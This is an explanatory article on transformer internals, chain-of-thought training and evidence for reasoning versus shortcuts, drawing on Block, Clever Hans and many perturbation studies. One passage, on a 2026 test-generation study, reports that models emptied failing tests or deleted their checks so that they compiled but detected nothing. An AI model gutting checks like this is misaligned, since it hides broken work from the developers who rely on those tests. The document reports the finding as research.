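# Reasoning and shortcuts in transformer models, and how repeated computation compares with human deliberation

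## How does a transformer arrive at an answer?

A transformer is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the core of the large language models behind ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. These models answer hard questions correctly often enough that researchers now dispute how they succeed rather than whether they do. Some researchers think the models reason, reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. Others think they rely largely on shortcuts, procedures that give right answers in the usual cases by using features that do not determine the answer in general. Much of the argument depends on how information moves through the network.

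### From a question to the next token

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a school problem as an illustration. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

Software first cuts the question into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an account of an interactive teaching tool, gives the example of "empowers", which becomes two tokens, "em" and "powers". The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the token's first hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Vaswani and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

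The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions packed into matrices Q, K and V, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. A single attention step at the end of the cafeteria question can therefore draw on "23", "20" and "6" together, however far back they are.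 A mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so no information comes from later positions. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel (eight in the 2017 design), and each can pick out different information.

The other part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Newer models use variations of this design. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) divides its feed-forward networks into many "experts" and sends each token through only a few, so each token uses 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the standard design, both parts of the layer add their output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it, so each layer refines what it receives. Cho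 and colleagues note that early layers tend to capture simple features of the text, while later ones represent more abstract meaning.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "9" might receive a high probability and "27" a lower one. The run from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass. A sampling procedure then picks one token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one.

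A transformer keeps some of its computation from one forward pass to the next, as *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model stores the keys and values it has computed for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so later tokens can use them. But only higher layers can read what a given layer produced, and the model doesn't store the top layer's output. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack. This restriction lets a computer process all positions of a training text at the same time.

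In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use this narrow return path to argue that a model's "aha" cannot mark a sudden change of inner state the way a person's does. They point out that the forward pass after "aha" differs from the previous one only by that one extra token. They are right that the text so far determines the prediction, because the model could rebuild its entire cache from the tokens. But their conclusion does not follow, because the computation that led to "aha" may well have differed from what went before, and higher layers can still read most of its intermediate results. Experiments are needed to find out whether the word reflects anything in that computation.

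### How training produces written reasoning

A model acquires its parameters in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. DeepSeek-AI used 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses the model's own attempts at questions. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each question and a program scored them. The algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score, divided the result by the standard deviation, and made attempts that scored above average more probable and those below average less probable. In the first version, R1-Zero, the score depended on the format and the correctness of the final answer, with no check on the intermediate steps. Neither stage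 directly favours a general method over a shortcut, because pretraining rewards any method that predicts the text and this kind of reinforcement learning rewards any method that reaches the right answer.

Writing out steps began as a prompting technique. A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), credits Nye and colleagues with an early form, "scratchpads" on which a model recorded intermediate computations, mainly for problems about computer programs. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question and found that large models imitated them. In their illustration, a model asked only for the answer to the cafeteria problem gave 27, but when shown an example with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.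 Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit and wrote fluent but illogical chains of steps.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked. Replacing the steps with a row of dots worked about as well as having no steps at all, and so did putting the chain of thought after the answer. In those models, the gain seems to have come from writing meaningful steps before the answer, and not merely from extra computation or a reminder of relevant knowledge. But the models had not been trained to use dots, so the result does not rule out that other models could learn to.

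By May 2022 researchers had found that asking a model to think step by step was enough, without worked examples. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first commercial reasoning model, after using reinforcement learning to train the model to produce long chains of thought unprompted. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompting trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

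OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but DeepSeek-AI published its own in January 2025. During training, R1-Zero's score on the same examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-AI added several thousand readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance, so at least in this case, the text that was easiest for people to follow was not quite the most useful to the model.

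Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was still a reasoning model in the sense that it was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers and wrote intermediate steps.

### Four meanings of "several passes"

People who say a model goes over a problem several times may mean quite different processes. The most basic is the succession of layers within one forward pass. Each layer passes on the complete hidden state at every position, so very little information has to be compressed between layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) puts the size of such a state at 40,960 bits for a model that uses 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. But designers fix the number of layers in advance, so an ordinary transformer applies the same stack to each token whether the question is trivial or very hard.

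A looped transformer sends the hidden states through some or all of its layers more than once before it writes anything. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that runs the hidden states through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications in total. The full hidden states pass from the first round to the second, as they would between layers of a 44-layer model, but the second round reuses the parameters of the first. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Astra uses some looping, though Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

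With a written chain of thought, the model repeats its computation by feeding its own text back in. Each forward pass sends one token back to the first layer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, roughly 2,700 times less than the hidden state behind it. (Both figures measure capacity, not how much of a hidden state the model actually uses.) According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or real doubt about which is right, and choosing a single word discards that information. But once the model has written an intermediate result, such as the "3" in the cafeteria problem, it can process that result through every layer and refer to it in every later step. The model can also correct a bad guess. In Raschka's example, a model looking for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product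 of 21 tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7.

Some experimental designs fall between looping and writing. The Coconut method skips choosing a word at some steps and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still chooses a word, but combines it with the previous top-layer state and feeds both into the bottom layer.

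Finally, a system can collect several complete attempts, from one model or from different ones. In the simplest version, self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and the system picks the most common final answer. No information passes between the attempts. Voting over 64 samples raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83%, and re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The 93% score depends on a scoring function that can rank a good answer highly even when it is not the most common one. Selection also mattered at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a version of o1 could submit 50 programs per problem. It earned 213 points by choosing them with test cases and a scoring function, while OpenAI estimated that random choice would have earned 156. Other systems let one attempt influence the next by giving the model written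 feedback from a checking program or a critique from another model. Text then carries information between attempts, as in a chain of thought, but some of it comes from outside the model that uses it.

### What the two sides dispute

Nobody in the debate denies that reasoning models produce valuable results. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) starts with a general-purpose OpenAI model having solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May. It contrasts this result with several studies that found invalid or unnecessary steps behind correct answers. For example, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University concluded in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that intermediate tokens improve performance but don't have a meaning that readers can rely on.

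Three researchers interviewed for the essay disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that writing out a chain of thought improves results, but that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without making the results worse. Subbarao Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that the intermediate tokens help them retrieve it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the models reason as a human would, and he attributes well-known negative results from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

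The two bodies of evidence conflict less directly than the dispute suggests. A correct proof shows that the answer is right, but not how the model found it. An invalid written step shows that the text is a poor record of the computation in the hidden states, which might still have been sound. Outsiders also have trouble examining the most important systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, and OpenAI released a rewritten summary for its mathematical result. Many of the critical studies therefore use smaller, open models, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that their findings may not always apply to the newest products. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that the field has a more basic problem because it lacks adequate methods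 for measuring machine cognition.

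## What separates reasoning from a shortcut?

A high score shows that a system can answer the questions on a test. Whether the score is also evidence of reasoning depends on what else could have produced the same answers. One alternative is pure memory, which philosophers described long before language models existed.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's argument has four premises.

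1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Block suggests that they write what his Aunt Bertha would have said.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. It finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Whatever the judge says, the reply makes sense.
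4. The machine is not intelligent. The programmers thought of every reply beforehand, and Block credits the machine itself with "the intelligence of a toaster".

If the premises hold, sensible replies do not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces them. Block accepts that Martians could process information very differently from people and still be intelligent, so he does not require the process to be human.

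One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block put the number of conversations at around 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was challenging a claim about the concept of intelligence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that it is logically possible but argues that this makes no practical difference. A real machine has to fit in the universe, so if it passes a long test, it cannot have memorised its answers.

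Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a memorising machine could hold a conversation before running out of storage. A machine as large as the universe that stored one bit in every Planck volume, a space about 10^-35 metres across, would hold about 2^610 bits. Speech carries roughly 17 bits a second (200 words a minute at 5 bits a word), so each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger, and the machine would run out of storage after 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces this to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would run out in less than six seconds.

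A language model that keeps up a long conversation is therefore not Block's machine. But the calculation rules out only a complete table, not a compact collection of tricks. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words such as "father" and returned stock replies. Block thought a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people.

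*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) rejects the fourth premise. If a program could model a human mind, automatic rules could convert it into a giant table without anyone composing the replies. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it the intelligence of the original. The objection has some force for language models, whose parameters are also produced automatically and may store conclusions that people once reached by reasoning. But the difference between remembering and reasoning still matters in practice, because a stored conclusion does not help with a problem that nobody has worked through.

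### Clever Hans and the cow on the beach

Real shortcuts need far less storage than Block's table. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. He reported in *Clever Hans* that Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not. The questioners were unknowingly giving him the answers by leaning forward slightly after asking and jerking their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number.

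Pfungst also controlled the cue by asking Hans to add 3 and 4, then staying still until the horse had tapped 14 times. Hans gave 14 as his answer. Another of Pfungst's experiments shows how a poor control can mislead. When Hans wore smaller blinders, the experimenters could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether he had seen the questioner. Anyone who counted those trials as "not seen", as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need to see anybody.

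Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in machines. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In a toy example, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers varied the positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to use position instead of shape. The training pictures could not have corrected this, because shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have given the right answers.

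The same thing happens with real photographs. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. One system that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in its X-rays, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same coincidences, so it cannot reveal that a model relies on them. Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", since grass is a good sign of a cow if the classifier only has to work on farms.

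Failures need as much care to interpret as successes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that seem to float, so they may drop things only because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases, the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, but when researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, he never mastered its grammar. A model that gets a long sum wrong may lack the method, or it may have the method but lose track of the steps. Letting it write down its working would help to show which is true.

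### Four ways to add two numbers

Take the sum 4,718,265,093 + 3,164,907,528, which comes to 7,883,172,621.

A system could look up the sum of two ten-digit numbers in a table. A complete table would need about 8 × 10^19 entries, one for each pair. That is about 50 million entries for every parameter in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. A model may remember sums that appear often in its training text, but it cannot have stored them all.

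Rules of thumb need almost no storage. The leading digits show that the total is a little under 7.9 billion, and 3 + 8 means that it ends in 1. For the digits in between, one could add up each column and include a carry only if the digits in the column immediately to its right add up to 10 or more. This rule gives the correct answer here, but it fails when the column to the right adds up to exactly 9 and receives a carry itself, because that column then produces a carry that the rule leaves out. With random digits, the rule gets about 35% of ten-digit sums wrong. Looking at two columns to the right cuts the failures to 3.6%, and looking at three cuts them to 0.3%.

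An exact method can also work on all the columns at once. Columns whose digits add up to 10 or more always send a carry, those that add up to 8 or less never do, and those that add up to 9 send a carry only if they receive one. Two neighbouring columns therefore form a single block, which behaves like its left-hand column unless that column adds up to 9, when it behaves like the right-hand one. Blocks combine into larger blocks in the same way. Four rounds of combining are enough to find every carry in a ten-digit sum, and then all the digits of the answer can be filled in together.

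The school method starts at the right and carries digit by digit. It takes ten steps, and each step after the first depends on the carry from the one before.

If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from one another, the school method and the parallel method both qualify. Lookup does not, because there are no steps between the question and the answer. The rule of thumb is harder to classify. Nearly all of its steps are valid, but it assumes that no carry arrives from beyond the columns it includes. The more columns it includes, the less often this assumption causes an error, and at ten columns the rule is exact. The boundary between a shortcut and a sound method is therefore partly a matter of degree. A pocket calculator is also hard to classify. It adds exactly and computes real carries, but few people would say that it reasons, because it applies one fixed procedure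 and cannot adapt it.

### How much a perfect score proves

A heuristic that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of a perfect score on 100 random items and a 0.7% chance on 500. The three-column rule for addition is even harder to detect, with a 73% chance of a perfect score on 100 random sums and a 21% chance on 500. A perfect score on 100 items is only 2.7 times as likely from an exact method as from the heuristic that fails 1% of the time, so it is weak evidence that a model knows how to add.

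Random testing is much better at ruling out luck. Shieber compares it to throwing darts at random at a partly red board, where the share that land on red soon shows roughly how much of the board is red. If a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, the chance that it gets more than 75 out of 100 random ones right is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 questions and the same 75% threshold, it is about 1 in 10^27. But this guarantee covers only the population the questions were drawn from, and benchmark questions tend to come from the same kinds of exams, textbooks and websites as the training data. Even a system that fails on only a small share of cases can fail on the ones that matter most.

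A tester who suspects a particular weakness can find it with very few items. In the sum 3,482,615,907 + 6,517,384,093, the right-hand column adds up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so a carry travels across the entire number. The rule of thumb gets this sum wrong unless it uses all ten columns. But the tester has to guess what the shortcut is, and a language model may use one that no person would think of.

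### Three tests, and who would reject them

Together, these cases suggest three tests of whether a system reasons on a given task.

**Does the method generalise to unusual cases?** For addition, the unusual cases are sums with long runs of carries. Block would not accept a pass as proof, because his machine has an entry for every case. Firestone's distinction means that a failure is not conclusive either. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) objects to using such tests on models that have had only pretraining, because these models may be producing a likely continuation rather than a correct answer. Good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, so a likely continuation of "Answer:" may be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of why it is wrong.

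**Do the intermediate results cause the answer?** If a researcher changes a carry from 0 to 1 inside the system, the next digit should go up by one. Pfungst did something similar when he delayed his head movement and found that Hans's answer depended on the movement, not the sum. People who judge intelligence by behaviour alone would consider this test irrelevant. One of Block's critics argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. The test is also too lenient, since the carries inside a pocket calculator cause its answers too.

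One test of reasoning is whether the answer changes correctly when the premises change. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 15 is 42, but in base eight it is 44, so a calculator built only for base ten fails this test. The test can also expose shortcuts in logic. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas argue that a pretrained model can reach valid conclusions as a by-product of word patterns. One known pattern is to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. This pattern correctly completes "All cats are mammals. All mammals are animals. Therefore all cats are" with "animals", but it completes "All cats are animals. All dogs are animals. Therefore all cats are" with "dogs", which does not follow from the premises.

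Some would say the third test is too strict, since many people who add fluently in base ten would struggle in base eight, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. Sceptics could object that it is too lenient, because textbooks contain many worked examples in base eight for a model to draw on. The second objection is easier to answer, by choosing a less familiar premise.

Of the three tests, Block's table would clearly fail only the causal one, because the table has no intermediate results to change. The other two are easier to apply to commercial models, whose internal states outsiders usually cannot inspect.

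### Retrieval and new mathematics

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the best-known account of how language models succeed without reasoning. Kambhampati calls the process approximate retrieval, because a language model reconstructs a probable continuation word by word, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. By 2026 he had extended the account to reasoning models, telling Quanta Magazine that their written steps work like the words a person mumbles to jog their memory. Coding and mathematics suit these models because checking whether a program runs or a proof is correct gives a clear training signal. The model can then absorb enough examples of what good steps look like to assemble a plausible result without learning a general procedure.

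Some evidence fits this account. In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) asked four models from 2025, including GPT-5, to write tests for two database programs. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many the tests detected. For LevelDB, whose public code was almost certainly in the training data, all four models wrote tests that detected 100% of the faults when given only the source code. For SAP HANA, whose code is private, the best result was 25%. When their tests failed to compile, the models often emptied them or removed the checks, which let the tests compile but made them useless.

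The comparison is not clear-cut. The SAP HANA component was more than three times as long as LevelDB, and the researchers ran each configuration only twice. Giving GPT-5 the files that the SAP HANA code depended on raised its score from 10% to 25%, so part of the gap came from missing information. LevelDB's own human-written tests detected only 53% of the faults, so copying them could not by itself have produced a score of 100%.

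Open mathematical problems are a stronger test of whether a model is just recalling an answer, because nobody has written the answer down. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It did so in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine, and two human experts then used another OpenAI model to produce the published summary of its reasoning. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

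Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. A rediscovered solution may already have been in the training text, so only the improvements are evidence that the AI did more than recall a known solution.

The unit distance result is clearer evidence of reasoning because the model cannot have recalled a finished argument. Its training text would probably have pointed it toward the wrong answer, since that text repeated a conjecture that turned out to be false.

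Kambhampati can still reply that the model stitched together known techniques, as mathematicians often do. But a proof fails if a single essential step is wrong. A process that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot notice its mistakes completes a 500-step argument correctly only 0.7% of the time. Many attempts and an outside proof checker could make up for this. However, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the suggestion that a proof checker had been involved in the unit distance proof. If he is right, the model itself could probably distinguish valid steps from those that only looked plausible. An account of retrieval that includes this ability is a theory of how a language model reasons, rather than an alternative to reasoning.

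Approximate retrieval may still explain a model's more routine answers. A proof shows that the model succeeded once, but not how many other problems it failed to solve or whether it handles ordinary questions in the same way. To check planning problems directly, Kambhampati proposed making approximate retrieval less effective and seeing whether the model can still find a plan.

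## Do correct answers survive changes to the problem?

Kambhampati's suggestion for planning problems applies to almost any task. A researcher takes a question that a model answers correctly, changes something that doesn't affect the solution, and asks again. If the model works out its answers, it should do about as well as before. If it relies on a remembered answer or a familiar pattern, its score may fall. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls such a drop a robustness failure, meaning performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable.

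### Old problems with new details

An early study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and with the rules changed, such as addition in base ten and then in base nine. The models could do some of the changed versions, but they did consistently worse on them than on the usual ones.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers without changing the reasoning needed to solve them. Accuracy fell for many models, and adding a single clause that didn't affect the answer cut it by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

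Later work has weakened that case. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined 20 models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant effect in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several of those eight. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant material to the same 100 problems. Performance collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Most changes in wording and format also had little effect on stronger models.

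The best models of early 2026 also lose little accuracy when harder mathematics problems are changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, the exam OpenAI used to test o1. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell far more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models handled substituted terms fairly well, but some fell to 0% when the changes distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually. Those models may have failed because they could not read the altered problems, even if they were able to solve them.

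Typing errors cause more trouble. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning first. The drop was larger than in standard mode, and mathematical word problems were affected most. Misspelling a word changes its tokens, and an early misreading may then carry through the whole chain of thought. Rewording can also still lower a strong model's accuracy on a particular problem. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes an olympiad-style problem on which GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, but this is a selected example and doesn't show how often such drops happen.

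### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much easier problem. For example, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is one of them. The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times per prompt.

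GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer. But GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another. With 60 attempts at each version, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 13 percentage points, so the choice of numbers must have caused the difference.

Nezhurina and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the opening of the problem and changed the final question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. Models that had failed on the original did well on all three, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could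 evidently read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one, but they could not reliably recognize that the original question required these steps. The experiment does not explain why a model failed with some numbers and not others.

The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly all of the original versions, as well as versions with Bob in place of Alice, but did much worse on an unpublished variant that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original had leaked into its training data, and they reproduced the pattern in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training on examples of the original problem raised that model's score from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the variant with both names. Leakage could therefore have caused Claude's results, but this experiment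 doesn't establish that it did.

Reasoning models did better, but many were still unstable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but averaged 59% on a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version.

The best counterexamples in the study's own data are OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which scored above 70% and varied little between versions of the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues cannot rule out that these models had seen similar problems, but the models may equally have learned to solve them. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one narrow family of problems. Still, the study shows that a model can score high on hard mathematics and fail a problem that needs one addition.

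### Taking away the right option

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice benchmarks with "None of the other answers". This new option is then correct, so a model can no longer succeed by picking out a phrase it associates with the question. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models. Models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others, but larger models did not reliably lose less than smaller ones.

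The researchers also compared models' scores on MMLU, a public benchmark, and UNED-Access, a private set of questions. Models scored slightly higher on the private questions, so exposure to the public ones cannot explain most of their success. But replacing the right option lowered scores more on MMLU, which suggests that the models recalled some of those answers from memory. Professional translation between English and Spanish changed scores very little.

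The main problem with this test is that the altered question is harder. If a model judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it rejects all three only 73% of the time, even if it would have recognised the right answer had it been listed. A moderate drop is therefore compatible with sound reasoning from incomplete knowledge, but a drop of 93% is harder to explain this way. Several large models did worse than random guessing, which suggests a preference for plausible wrong answers over "none", not just a gap in memory.

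Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, went further by testing each model both with and without the answer options. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. In some runs, the models were given the options but not the question.

A model with options can guess, so the researchers subtracted the benefit of guessing. Their measure is

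E = (A₁ − 1/k) − A₂(k − 1)/k,

where A₁ is accuracy with options, A₂ is accuracy without them and k is the number of options. Take a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without. Guessing on the 40% it cannot answer would bring it to 70%, so E is 20 percentage points. Those points come from information in the options.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning, and the gap was wider for reasoning models. Only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them could be explained innocently, by the model working out an approximate answer and choosing the nearest option. Some answers could also be guessed from the options alone. Qwen3 32B, an open reasoning model, beat random guessing by 13 points without seeing any questions.

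In further runs without the question, the researchers replaced one option with a version of "none of the above". With four options, they replaced the right one in a quarter of the questions and a wrong one in the rest. The advantage of reasoning models over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. When a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could see the question, it chose "none" 58% of the time when that was correct and avoided it 94% of the time when it was not, so an attraction to the unusual option does not explain its errors. Using more and harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem either.

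Some of the gain from seeing the options may come from reasoning, since substituting each option into an equation is a valid way to find the one that fits. This does not explain how models choose an answer without seeing the question. Strict automatic marking may also have lowered the free-answer scores, because the program rejected, for instance, a number with only its last digit wrong.

Even where the method is valid, most users need a different ability. Raman and colleagues cite a study of people's conversations with ChatGPT in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. They found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options when a model had to finish reasoning before seeing the options and then pick a letter immediately. The conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026), adds that the wrong option a model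 chooses often reveals little about the mistake it made.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the size of four puzzles while keeping their rules fixed. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two groups of n checkers, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

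The team, also at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

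Two further findings attracted most of the attention. Reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the researchers put a complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the results as evidence that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases in their training data.

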